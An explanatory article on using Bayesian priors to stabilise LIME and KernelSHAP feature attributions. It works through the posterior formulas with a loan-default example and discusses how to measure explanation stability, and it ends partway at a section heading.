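# Bayesian priors in local explanation methods: using prior knowledge to stabilise feature attributions

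## How local surrogate explanations work and why they vary

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, measuring how much each feature contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP are two popular ways of computing one. Both treat the model as a black box, run it on altered copies of the input, and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. Because the altered copies are random and usually few, a second run on the same input can return different numbers. Around 2020 researchers began adding a Bayesian prior to the fit, which specifies in advance what the numbers probably are and how much confidence that guess deserves. A prior makes the explanation more stable, but a bad one stabilises it around the wrong values.

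Local surrogate explanations are post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, terms that Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) define in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. A post-hoc explanation is made after training and does not change the model. A local explanation covers a single prediction. A model-agnostic explanation works for any model because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

### A refused loan, explained with LIME

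Suppose a bank's model estimates an applicant's chance of default at 0.71, and the bank refuses the loan. The model is an ensemble of a thousand decision trees, so nobody can work out the reason for the estimate by inspecting it. It uses four features: yearly income, debt as a share of income, the share of the card limit in use, and years in the current job.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for this situation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's public code handles tabular data. The code first divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of a training set. To make a perturbation, an altered copy of the applicant, it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value inside that bin. By default, it makes 5,000 perturbations. Because it draws each feature independently, a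 perturbation may combine values that rarely occur together in real applicants. The code then queries the black box on every perturbation.

Perturbations that resemble the applicant should count for more. The proximity kernel handles this by giving each one the weight exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features that have left the applicant's bin and ν is the kernel width. The default width is √(0.75d) for d features. With four features, each departure multiplies the weight by about 0.85. Some invented rows show the data that LIME now holds:

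| | Income | Debt | Card limit used | Years in job | Same bin as applicant? | Predicted default | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 24,000 | 45% | 92% | 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Perturbation | 25,500 | 47% | 30% | 3.5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Perturbation | 61,000 | 43% | 95% | 12 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Perturbation | 58,000 | 12% | 25% | 14 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

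LIME fits the surrogate model to the column of ones and zeros, and the fitted coefficients β are the explanation. They minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the black box's outputs and the linear predictions, plus a penalty on large coefficients, which has little effect at these default settings.

The coefficients are easiest to interpret when the kernel is so wide that all perturbations count equally. By the formula Garreau and von Luxburg derive for this case, the coefficient of card use is the average prediction among perturbations that stay in the applicant's card-use bin, minus the average among those that leave it. A value of 0.25 means that heavy card use goes with a predicted default risk that is 25 percentage points higher on average. For text and images, the procedure is the same except that LIME switches features off by deleting words or greying out superpixels,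 which are contiguous patches of similar pixels.

### What KernelSHAP changes

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept LIME's weighted linear fit but replaced its weights, which they regarded as heuristic. Their method, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders of adding the features one at a time, and the values sum to the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction. To recover these values from a regression, KernelSHAP drops the penalty and gives a perturbation that keeps s of M features the weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For the four-feature loan, perturbations that keep one or three features get a weight of 0.25, and those that keep two get 0.125. These weights are largest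 for perturbations that keep very few or nearly all of the features, whereas LIME's fall steadily with distance from the applicant. A program can query all sixteen combinations of four features, but thirty features have more than a billion combinations, so KernelSHAP has to sample them, which introduces randomness as it does in LIME.

### Random perturbations and the price of a query

Suppose that, with unlimited queries, the loan applicant's coefficients would be 0.25 for card use and 0.20 for debt, and that the black box's outputs scatter around the linear fit with a standard deviation of 0.2. With n = 100 equally weighted perturbations, about 25 keep card use in the applicant's bin and 75 do not. The standard error of each coefficient is 0.2 × √(1/25 + 1/75), or about 0.046. In roughly one run in five, debt gets the larger coefficient and the bank gives the applicant a different main reason.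 At n = 5,000, the standard error falls below 0.007 and the order practically never changes.

In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran LIME three times with n = 100 on a photograph that Inception V3, a neural network that classifies images, labels "Bernese mountain dog". The four patches ranked most important differed noticeably between runs. The researchers kept n small because LIME's running time grew in proportion to it. On their machine, an application that needed an answer within 20 seconds could use only about 100 perturbations. At that rate, 5,000 would take about 17 minutes.

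Nearly all of that time is spent querying the black box rather than fitting the regression. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that, with n = 5,000, a laptop explained a prediction of a thousand-tree random forest in under three seconds, while a prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. For the bank's tree ensemble, then, a few more seconds will remove the sampling noise. With a slow model, one has to accept the noise, so a prior is most useful there.

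In principle, more queries remove this kind of variation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients of tabular LIME converge to a fixed vector as n grows. How fast they converge depends heavily on the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the weighting to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found nearly the opposite for images. Two runs with different random seeds and 16,384 perturbations each had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical selections.

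Tan and colleagues argue that LIME gives the most weight to perturbations close to the input but rarely samples them. LIME switches each superpixel off with probability one half, so with 20 superpixels a typical perturbation lacks ten of them. At the default image kernel width of 0.25, such a perturbation gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even one that lacks a single superpixel gets only about 10⁻⁷, and perturbations lacking at most one are so rare that one appears, on average, in every three sets of 16,384 draws. The penalty term then dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues fix this by drawing perturbations close to the input, and their method converges to the same limit as LIME with far fewer queries. This fix should probably come before adding a prior to image explanations, since the prior would otherwise compensate for a sampling scheme that gives almost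 every query negligible weight.

How much explanations vary between runs also depends on the task. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to mimic COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, and ran LIME 50 times on each of two records. The same five features appeared repeatedly. In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of energy systems, ten runs agreed closely for fault detection but varied more for a neural network that predicts energy use, on cases near the boundary between building types. *Green LIME* (2025) nevertheless reports that run-to-run instability is the most frequent criticism of LIME, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists it among the method's limitations.

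### Variation that more queries leave in place

Extra queries make the explanation for a given kernel width more precise, but the explanation still depends on the width. When Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a model trained on a wine dataset, a coefficient changed sign. A user would have concluded that the feature raised or lowered the prediction depending on the width they used.

Zhang and colleagues show why there may be no single correct setting. They built synthetic data in which a decision tree first sorts cases into six groups by three features, and other features determine the outcome within some groups. With LIME's default sampling spread, 100 runs on a case from one such group mostly returned the three sorting features. With a tenth of the spread, they returned the features that mattered inside the group. Each answer is true of the model at a different scale, and the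 user has to decide which scale fits the question. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and count the perturbation distribution among the choices users rarely see.

Explanations can also vary because the input changes slightly. If the top quartile of card use starts at 91%, a small repayment that takes the applicant from 92% to 90% moves that feature into the bin below. Garreau and von Luxburg show that LIME's tabular explanation depends on the applicant's values only through their bins. Apart from sampling noise, the explanation therefore stays the same as long as no value crosses a bin edge, and it may change completely when one does. This change comes from the explainer, but a model can also have a real threshold near the applicant, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. More queries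 cannot remove either effect, though they help distinguish both from sampling noise.

Finally, a linear surrogate may fit the model poorly. It gives card use a single coefficient, which cannot describe a model that treats heavy card use as dangerous only when income is low. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model which is highly non-linear even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) state that as the number of perturbations goes to infinity, uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, but the error term converges to the bias of the linear model. The remedy is a different surrogate or a smaller neighbourhood. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses both, fitting a flexible curve to perturbations drawn from a ball around the input, and reports significantly lower error than LIME on every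 dataset and classifier it tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses trees as the surrogate. With these surrogates, the user no longer gets one number per feature.

Terminology in this literature is loose. *ABLE* (2025) uses "stability" both for small noise in the input and for a change of random seed, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) also includes changes to the underlying model. Slack and colleagues distinguish the first two. They call an explanation inconsistent if repeated runs on the same input with the same settings disagree, and unstable if a negligible change to the input alters it substantially. The distinction matters because a larger n fixes poor consistency but may leave poor stability unchanged. Kernel robustness (how little an explanation changes with the kernel width) and fidelity (how accurately it reflects what the black box does)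 are separate properties.

### Bias, variance and what a prior adds

Statisticians divide the error of an estimate into variance and bias. Variance is how much the estimate scatters over repeated runs, and bias is the difference between its average and the quantity being estimated. A procedure that returned 0.10 for every feature of every applicant would have no variance but would be useless, so agreement between runs is not enough to show that an explanation is right.

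A prior reduces the random variation in an explanation but can bias it. It is a probability distribution over the coefficients, set before the current queries. Its mean gives the coefficients one expects, and its precision expresses how confident one is in them. After the queries, Bayes' rule combines the prior with the answers into a posterior distribution, whose mean becomes the new explanation. With a single feature, this mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate from the queries alone. For example, the bank might have explained forty similar refusals last month and found an average card-use coefficient of 0.22. Using that average as the prior mean reduces the effect of today's random draws because the average does not depend on them.

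If the prior mean gets half the weight, the scatter between runs halves. When the unlimited-query value is 0.25 and the prior mean is 0.22, the explanation averages 0.235, so the bias is small compared with the gain in stability. With a prior mean of 0.05, the explanation averages 0.15, a much larger bias, yet the runs agree just as closely. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad".

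The posterior also has a width, which ordinary LIME does not report. Slack and colleagues explained one COMPAS record with 100 and then with 2,000 perturbations, and LIME's coefficients from the two runs contradicted each other. Their Bayesian version gave each coefficient a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability. At 100 perturbations the intervals overlapped too much to rank any feature first, but at 2,000 they were narrow enough to put "Female" clearly first. Their prior included no knowledge of the case, so the method showed how uncertain the coefficients were but did not make them steadier than LIME's.

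### Attribution priors and the model's own uncertainty

The phrase "attribution prior" usually refers to a view about which features a model ought to use, imposed while the model is being trained. For example, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small language models with an extra loss term that penalises any gap between the model's own word attributions and a set of target scores. Earlier work that it cites, by Liu and Avci (2019), set the target to one for toxic words and zero for identity terms. Training of this kind changes the model's predictions, whereas a prior on the explainer's coefficients leaves the model unchanged and affects only the estimate of what it does. Confusing the two would be a serious mistake in an audit, because the belief that a lender should ignore postcode is a reasonable training target but a terrible prior for finding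 out whether the lender's model does ignore it.

The posterior describes uncertainty about the linear surrogate's coefficients, not the black box's confidence in its prediction. In the loan example, a narrow credible interval around the card-use coefficient means only that the queries and the prior have determined that coefficient precisely. The model's default estimate of 0.71 could still be badly wrong.

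## Computing an explanation from a prior and a set of queries

A Bayesian version of LIME uses the same perturbations, queries and proximity weights as the original. It adds one assumption about how the black box's outputs scatter around the linear surrogate and another about where the coefficients probably lie. Zhao et al. and Slack et al. used Gaussian distributions for both. The posterior then has an exact formula, so the prior adds almost nothing to the running time, nearly all of which is spent querying the black box.

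### From prior to posterior

Let X be the table of perturbations, with one row per perturbation and one column per feature, and let y be the list of the black box's outputs. W is a square matrix with the proximity weights w₁, …, wₙ on its diagonal. The likelihood gives the probability of each output for a given set of coefficients β:

yᵢ ~ N(xᵢβ, 1/(αwᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the i-th row of X, and N(a, b) is a Gaussian distribution with mean a and variance b. The noise precision α is one over the variance of the gap between the output and the linear prediction, for a perturbation of weight 1. In the loan example, the outputs scattered around the fit with a standard deviation of 0.2, so α = 1/0.2² = 25.

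The prior on the coefficients is

β ~ N(μ0, I/λ)

where μ0 lists the expected coefficients, λ is the prior precision and I is the identity matrix. Every coefficient therefore has the same prior variance, 1/λ. With λ = 50 the prior standard deviation is 0.14, which puts each coefficient within about 0.28 of its expected value with 95% probability. In *Lecture notes on ridge regression* (2015), van Wieringen replaces λI with a general matrix, which allows a different precision for each feature and links between features. The algebra below works the same way.

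Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Up to a constant, minus the logarithm of the product is

½α Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + ½λ Σⱼ(βⱼ − μ0ⱼ)²

The first sum is LIME's weighted squared error. The second grows as the coefficients move away from their prior means. Both are quadratic in β, so their total is too, and a density with a quadratic logarithm is Gaussian, an argument that the slides of the University of Toronto's *Bayesian Gaussian / Linear Models* go through for the general case. Collecting the terms that contain β, and writing X′ for the transpose of X, gives

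½β′(λI + αX′WX)β − β′(λμ0 + αX′Wy)

The matrix in the first bracket is the posterior precision. Setting the gradient to zero gives the posterior mean:

P = λI + αX′WX
μn = P⁻¹(λμ0 + αX′Wy)

The vector μn is the new explanation, and the diagonal of P⁻¹ contains the posterior variances of the coefficients.

The precision P starts at λI, and every query adds to it. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) writes out this update query by query, with each perturbation adding its proximity weight times the outer product of its row with itself. The order of the queries makes no difference, so a program can process them in batches and stop at any point. P does not depend on the outputs y, so for fixed α and λ, the perturbations alone determine the width of the posterior. Even an output that strongly conflicts with the prior moves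 the mean without widening the interval.

### The posterior mean as a weighted average

Let β̂ be the weighted least-squares fit, the explanation that the queries would give without a prior. It satisfies X′WXβ̂ = X′Wy. Substituting this into the posterior mean gives

μn = P⁻¹λI μ0 + P⁻¹αX′WX β̂

The matrices multiplying μ0 and β̂ sum to the identity, so the posterior mean is a matrix-weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares fit.

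With one feature the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose that every perturbation has the same weight w and that the feature has mean zero and standard deviation one, so that its squared values sum to n. Then

μn = kμ0 + (1 − k)β̂, with k = λ/(λ + αwn)

The prior share k is the fraction of the explanation that comes from the prior mean. Take λ = 50, α = 1, w = 0.5 and n = 100. The queries contribute αwn = 50 to the precision, as much as the prior does, and k is one half. With a prior mean of 0.30, three runs on the same input might look like this:

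| Run | Least-squares estimate | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The gap between the highest and lowest runs falls from 0.30 to 0.15. With n = 1,000 and everything else unchanged, the queries contribute 500 and the prior's share drops to 9%, so a fixed λ matters less as the number of queries grows.

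All three runs have the same posterior standard deviation, 1/√(50 + 50) = 0.10. Under the model's assumptions, the posterior mean varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.07. The posterior standard deviation is larger because it also includes uncertainty about the prior mean, which is the same in every run. A 95% credible interval therefore describes where the coefficient is likely to lie, not the range in which 95% of repeated runs will fall.

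### Several features, and directions the queries do not reach

With several features, a coefficient's posterior mean can fall outside the range between its prior mean and its least-squares estimate. Suppose card use and debt are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8 across the perturbations, with λ, α, w and n as before. For card use, the prior mean and the least-squares estimate are both 0.30. For debt, the prior mean is 0.10 and the estimate is 0.40. The posterior means are 0.37 for card use and 0.22 for debt. The prior pulls the debt coefficient down, and because the features are positively correlated, the card use coefficient rises to make up for part of that reduction.

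The average becomes simple again for the sum and the difference of the two coefficients. The queries contribute a precision of 90 to the direction in which both coefficients rise together, because the perturbations often change both features at once. They contribute only 10 to the direction in which one rises and the other falls. The prior contributes 50 to each direction, so its share is 36% for the sum and 83% for the difference. The same explanation can therefore depend mainly on the queries for whether card use and debt together matter, and mainly on the prior for which of them matters more.

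LIME's tabular code draws each feature independently, which keeps such correlations small when n is large. With few perturbations, they arise by chance, and when there are fewer perturbations than features, the queries give no information about some directions. As van Wieringen explains, n rows of data can determine at most n independent combinations of coefficients. For a photograph with 150 superpixels and 100 perturbations, at least 50 combinations remain undetermined. Moving β along these directions changes none of the surrogate's 100 predictions, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution. In these directions the prior share is exactly 1. The posterior mean equals the prior mean and the variance stays at 1/λ, however small λ is.

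A small example in van Wieringen's notes shows the effect with a prior mean of zero. The first of three columns is the sum of the other two, so the data provide no information about β₁ − β₂ − β₃. The coefficients are 0.614, 0.548 and 0.066 with a ridge penalty of 1, and 0.269, 0.267 and 0.002 with a penalty of 10. In both cases β₁ equals β₂ + β₃, because the penalty sets the undetermined combination to its prior value of zero. With a prior mean of (0.3, 0, 0), the combination would equal 0.3 at every penalty, again without support from the data.

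Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem in their image experiments by keeping only five features whenever n was no larger than the number of superpixels. Anyone who keeps all the features should at least compare each posterior variance with 1/λ. If the two are nearly equal, the coefficient comes almost entirely from the prior.

### Using ordinary ridge software

LIME's own fit, with its small penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, is a ridge regression. Dividing the expression for minus the log posterior by ½α turns it into

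Σᵢ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + (λ/α) Σⱼ(βⱼ − μ0ⱼ)²

which is a ridge problem with penalty λ/α, except that the penalty pulls towards μ0. Most ridge software pulls only towards zero. A change of variable removes the difference. Write δ = β − μ0 for the correction to the prior mean. Since y − Xβ = (y − Xμ0) − Xδ, the steps are:

1. Subtract the prior's predictions Xμ0 from the black box's outputs.
2. Fit a weighted ridge regression to what remains, with penalty λ/α.
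3. Add μ0 to the fitted coefficients.

In run 1 above, the least-squares estimate of 0.10 becomes −0.20 after the subtraction. The penalty of 50 halves it to −0.10, and adding 0.30 gives 0.20, as in the table. If the software does not accept weights, multiplying each output and each row of X, including the intercept's column of ones, by √wᵢ has the same effect. The prior mean μ0 must be on the same scale as the columns, so if the software standardises features internally, μ0 must be specified for the standardised features.

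The recipe is useful because the available Bayesian code is awkward. According to the GitHub instructions for Zhao and colleagues' program, users need to copy a modified file into scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library, and the tested version is 0.22.1. Another port, visualime's *BayLIME extension*, has one regressor that fixes λ and another that fixes both λ and α, and equates them with Zhao and colleagues' "partial" and "full" informative priors. Both priors include a known mean in the original method, but visualime's source code has no argument for one, so its prior stays centred on zero. With the settings of the three-run example, run 1 would be 0.05 instead of 0.20. Subtracting Xμ0 before fitting and adding μ0 back afterwards corrects this. It also works when the software estimates α from the data, because the subtraction doesn't change the scatter around the line.

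The posterior mean depends on λ and α only through their ratio. Zhao and colleagues found that agreement between repeated explanations was practically identical for two settings with different values of λ and α but the same ratio of 20, and higher at a ratio of 200. The width of the posterior depends on both values, so multiplying λ and α by 100 leaves every coefficient unchanged but makes every interval ten times narrower. Reporting only a penalty therefore lets readers reproduce the explanation but not its credible intervals.

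### Leaving the intercept alone

A surrogate normally also has an intercept, a constant b added to every prediction, and the prior should not apply to it. Breheny writes in lecture notes on penalised regression that the reasoning behind shrinkage typically makes no sense for the intercept. Expecting most features to have small effects is no reason to expect the black box's average output to be near zero.

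Shrinking the intercept also distorts the other coefficients. Suppose a lender's model returned a default risk of 0.35 for everyone, so card use had no influence. The explanation is fitted to 100 equally weighted perturbations, 25 of which keep the applicant's card-use bin, with a penalty of 50 and a prior mean of zero. If the penalty covers the intercept, the intercept falls to 0.23 and card use gets a coefficient of 0.04, because it makes up part of the shortfall in the average. Leaving the intercept unpenalised gives the correct values of 0.35 and 0.

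To leave the intercept b free, one subtracts the weighted mean from y and from each column of X, fits β without an intercept, and then chooses b so that the surrogate matches the weighted average output. This is equivalent to a flat prior on b, and X in the formula for P is then the centred matrix. The BayesianRidge code in scikit-learn, which GitVerse mirrors, also excludes the intercept from the prior and reports no variance for it. The intercept still depends indirectly on the prior, because when the prior changes β, b also changes to keep the average prediction the same.

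### How many queries a prior is worth

Zhao and colleagues describe λ as a "pseudo-count", the number of data points behind the prior estimate. The formula for k shows that this interpretation holds only when α = 1. One query with full weight on a standardised feature adds α to the precision and the prior adds λ, so the prior is worth λ/α such queries. Its influence therefore depends on the size of λ relative to αwn rather than to n.

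The difference can be large. To explain the image classifier Inception V3, Zhao and colleagues took the prior mean from a method that uses the network's internal feature maps. They set λ to 54.8 by counting each of the 2,048 maps as one perturbed sample and multiplying the total by 8/299 to account for the maps' coarse resolution. In that experiment they estimated α from the data. If α were 20, which corresponds to gaps of about 0.22 between the outputs and the linear fit, a λ of 54.8 would be worth 2.7 fully weighted samples. Against 300 such samples, the prior's share would be under 1%.

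Feature variance and proximity weights also change this figure. A superpixel is either on or off, and a column that is on half the time has a variance of one quarter after centring. Each query then carries a quarter as much information as it would for a standardised feature, so the prior is equivalent to about 11 queries. The proximity weights can have a far larger effect. If the kernel gave every perturbation a weight of 0.001, matching λ = 54.8 would take about 2,700 perturbations, even for a standardised feature. The same λ can be negligible or overwhelming depending on the kernel, which is a good reason to compute the prior share and report it next to λ.

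Zhao and colleagues also set λ to the number of similar cases already explained. For the bank's forty earlier refusals, this gives λ = 40. With α = 25, the prior then counts as 1.6 fully weighted queries on a standardised feature, although each of the forty explanations may have used thousands of queries. For a prior to count as m such queries, λ must equal mα, so counting as 50 queries when α = 20 requires λ = 1,000.

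Some authors build α into the prior. Slack and colleagues give each coefficient a prior variance equal to the noise variance σ², which fixes λ at α and makes the prior worth one fully weighted query. They reason that someone who expects the surrogate to fit closely should also be more confident about the coefficients. Van Wieringen's Bayesian version scales the prior in the same way, so his penalty can be read as a number of samples. This convention suits a prior based on earlier runs of the same explainer, because their error also shrinks as the noise does. It is harder to justify for a prior from a different method, whose errors aren't particularly related to how well a line fits the black box. Because papers differ in whether they use this convention, a λ of 50 in one may correspond to 50/α in another.

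### What noise means when the black box is deterministic

Chugh and colleagues list noise in the model's predictions as a source of uncertainty in an explanation, along with finite samples, random sampling and the surrogate's approximation error. Most black boxes return the same output for the same input, so for them this noise is zero. The Gaussian term in the likelihood then represents what Slack and colleagues call the mismatch between the explanation and the black box's local decision surface. This mismatch is a fixed function of the input and looks random only because the explainer chooses its inputs at random.

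Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that random inputs and a nonlinear function are together enough to make fitted slopes vary, "even in the complete absence of error". They also warn that standard errors which assume a correct linear model can be too large or too small by any amount.

The posterior formula can understate or overstate how much the slope varies between repeated runs, even when the black box is a deterministic function of one standardised Gaussian feature. If the black box returns x², the best linear slope is zero and the residuals have a variance of 2. With 100 equally weighted queries and a negligible prior, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.14, but slopes from repeated runs have a standard deviation of about 0.32. The formula understates the variation because the largest residuals occur at extreme values of x, where a single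 point has the most influence on the slope. If the black box instead returns 1 within half a standard deviation of the centre and 0 elsewhere, the formula overstates the standard deviation by about a quarter.

Repeated inputs cause a related problem. An image with four superpixels has only sixteen on-off combinations. Once an explainer has queried all sixteen, further draws only return outputs it already has. Yet each repeat adds to P as though it were a new measurement, so the credible interval keeps narrowing. With a deterministic model, n should count only distinct queries, or the explainer should evaluate every combination once instead of sampling.

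### Proximity weights as noise precisions

The likelihood above assigns the output at perturbation i a variance of 1/(αwᵢ), so a perturbation with weight 0.5 has twice the noise variance of one with weight 1. University of Edinburgh lecture notes describe a case where noise variance really does differ between observations, a measuring instrument that reports a different noise variance for each reading. Proximity weights instead indicate how relevant a perturbation is to the applicant, and the black box's output is just as exact far from the applicant as nearby. The linear fit may well get worse with distance, but the squared gap between the fit and the black box's output need not grow in proportion to 1/w.

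For the posterior mean this hardly matters, since the weighting is a choice about which neighbourhood to explain. The posterior variance is more sensitive. If the gaps have the same variance at every distance, the run-to-run variance of the coefficients has the form that van Wieringen derives for weighted ridge regression, with W² in the middle:

αP⁻¹X′W²XP⁻¹

The posterior variance is P⁻¹, and the two generally differ even when the prior is negligible.

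How closely the posterior's width matches the estimate's actual variation between runs depends on where α comes from. Suppose that, for one standardised feature with a negligible prior, 10 of 100 perturbations have weight 1 and the other 90 have weight 0.01. The estimate then varies between runs about as much as if it were based on 12 equally weighted perturbations. If the user fixes α at its true value, the posterior is about as wide as it would be with 11. Slack and colleagues instead estimate the noise variance by summing the weighted squared residuals and dividing by n, the number of perturbations. Most of the weights here are close to zero, so this estimate is far too small, and the posterior is as narrow as if all 100 perturbations had full weight. The interval would have to be almost three times as wide to match the actual variation.

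One can estimate the scatter without assuming that the weights are noise precisions. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) describes the "sandwich" formula, which uses the observed squared gaps in place of an assumed noise variance and reduces to the usual result when the truth is linear with constant noise. For a fixed prior and fixed α, the corresponding formula here is P⁻¹(α² Σᵢ wᵢ²rᵢ² xᵢ′xᵢ)P⁻¹, where rᵢ is the gap at perturbation i. Buja and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap, which refits the regression to resampled input-output pairs and so needs no further queries. Both methods measure how much the explanation would change in another run. With a very strong prior, that change approaches zero whether or not the prior is right, so neither method can replace a credible interval for the coefficient.

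## Testing whether a prior has helped

Even a bad prior makes repeated explanations agree, so a fair test has to measure separately how much the explanations vary and how far they are from the correct answer. Most common measures cover only the variation, and an explainer that never queries the black box gets the best possible score on several of them.

### Agreement between repeated runs

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree. To test consistency, Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer 200 times on the same input and ranked the features in each run by the absolute size of their coefficients. For r runs and d features, one adds up the ranks of each feature and computes S, the sum of squared differences between these rank sums and their mean. Then

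W = 12S / [r²(d³ − d)]

W is 1 when every run gives the same order and 0 when all the rank sums are equal. Suppose three runs on the loan applicant give these ranks:

| | Card use | Debt | Income | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 3 | 6 | 11 | 10 |

The mean rank sum is 7.5, and the squared differences from it are 20.25, 2.25, 12.25 and 6.25, which add up to S = 41. The largest possible S for three runs and four features is 45, so W = 41/45, or about 0.91.

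An explainer that ignores the model and always returns its prior mean gives the same ranking in every run. If that ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, the rank sums are 3, 6, 9 and 12, S is 45 and W is 1. W would still be 1 if the true order were the reverse. Consistency is therefore not evidence that a ranking is correct, and a rise in W after someone adds a prior shows only that the prior influenced the rankings.

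W has other weaknesses. It counts every position equally, so if the three runs had disagreed about card use and debt instead of income and years in the job, W would still be 0.91, even though the bank would have given the applicant a different main reason. Long lists make this worse. If an explainer always ranks the same ten of 150 superpixels at the top, in the same order, and shuffles the 140 that have no effect, its W over many runs is only about 0.19. A strong prior with small but distinct means for those 140 superpixels could push W close to 1 without improving the part of the explanation that people read. W also depends on the number of runs, r. Purely random rankings have an average W of 1/r, which is 0.33 for three runs and 0.005 for 200. Since the ranks use absolute coefficients, W doesn't change if a feature switches from raising the prediction to lowering it.

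Zhao and colleagues added a second measure that gives important features more weight. It divides the variance of each feature's ranks by their mean, then averages these dispersions, weighting each by the feature's share of the total importance. In the table above, the dispersion is 0.09 for income, 0.10 for years in the job, and 0 for card use and debt. In Zhao and colleagues' worked example, which has the same ranks, the top two features hold about 95% of the importance, so the weighted dispersion is only 0.005. It would be about 0.21 if the top two had swapped places instead.

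This comes closer to what a reader cares about, but the explainer that always returns its prior again gets a perfect score of zero. The measure also can't distinguish explanations with the same ranking but different importances, although its inventors intended it to. When every run produces the same ranking, all the dispersions are zero, however much the coefficients vary.

### The top of the list

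A simpler approach is to compare only the few features that the explanation displays. The Jaccard overlap of two sets of features is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-three lists with two features in common have an overlap of 2/4, or 0.5. Chance agreement depends heavily on how many features there are, so a Jaccard score is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. With four features, two random top-three lists have an average overlap of 0.625, whereas two random top-five lists from 150 superpixels average about 0.02.

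Jaccard overlap does not depend on the order within the lists. Rank-biased overlap accounts for order by averaging the agreement at every depth of the list, with more weight near the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared these rank measures with the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions. In their version, swapping the last two of four features lowers the rank-biased overlap from 1 to 0.95, and swapping the first two lowers it to 0.75.

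Their experiments show how much the choice of measure matters. They reran SHAP five times on the same trained model and the same inputs, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, the data that SHAP uses to fill in absent features. To judge whether two runs disagreed badly, they compared each measure with a reference, its value for randomly generated explanations. On a credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit, practically no pair of runs exceeded the reference for Euclidean distance. For the top three features, between 10% and 65% of comparisons exceeded it, depending on the model and on how they drew the background rows. With one neural network, even the leading feature differed in 43% of comparisons, which is a problem whatever the reference. The contrast between measures depends partly on the references, since the one for distance assumes the same total importance for every input,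 and a prediction with small attributions will easily stay below it.

Euclidean distance is especially misleading in a test of priors. A zero-mean prior with a share of one half halves every coefficient, and so halves the distance between runs. If the features are uncorrelated across the perturbations and on the same scale, the feature ranking in each run does not change.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explain why some rankings are unreliable in the first place. They run an explainer 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and compute a distance between the distributions that is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation's k-stability, where k is a number of features and not the prior share, is the length of the longest top list in which every pair is at least a chosen distance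 apart. For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the distance is

(2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = Δ/2σ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. In the loan example, card use and debt have coefficients of 0.25 and 0.20 with a standard error of 0.046 at n = 100, which gives a distance of 0.58. At n = 5,000 it is practically 1.

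A prior's effect on this measure depends on the prior means. With a share of one half and the same mean for both features, the prior halves both the gap and the scatter, so the distance stays at 0.58. Prior means of 0.10 for card use and 0.30 for debt raise the distance to 0.94, but they also put the two features in the wrong order. Conti and colleagues prove that an explainer that converges on the true importances will reach the maximum score, but so can one that converges on any other values. In their experiments, SHAP scored a constant 1 on two datasets because its output hardly changed between runs. They included an explainer with random output to calibrate the bottom of the scale. In a test of priors, it would be just as useful to include one with constant output to calibrate the top.

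### Changes to the kernel width and the input

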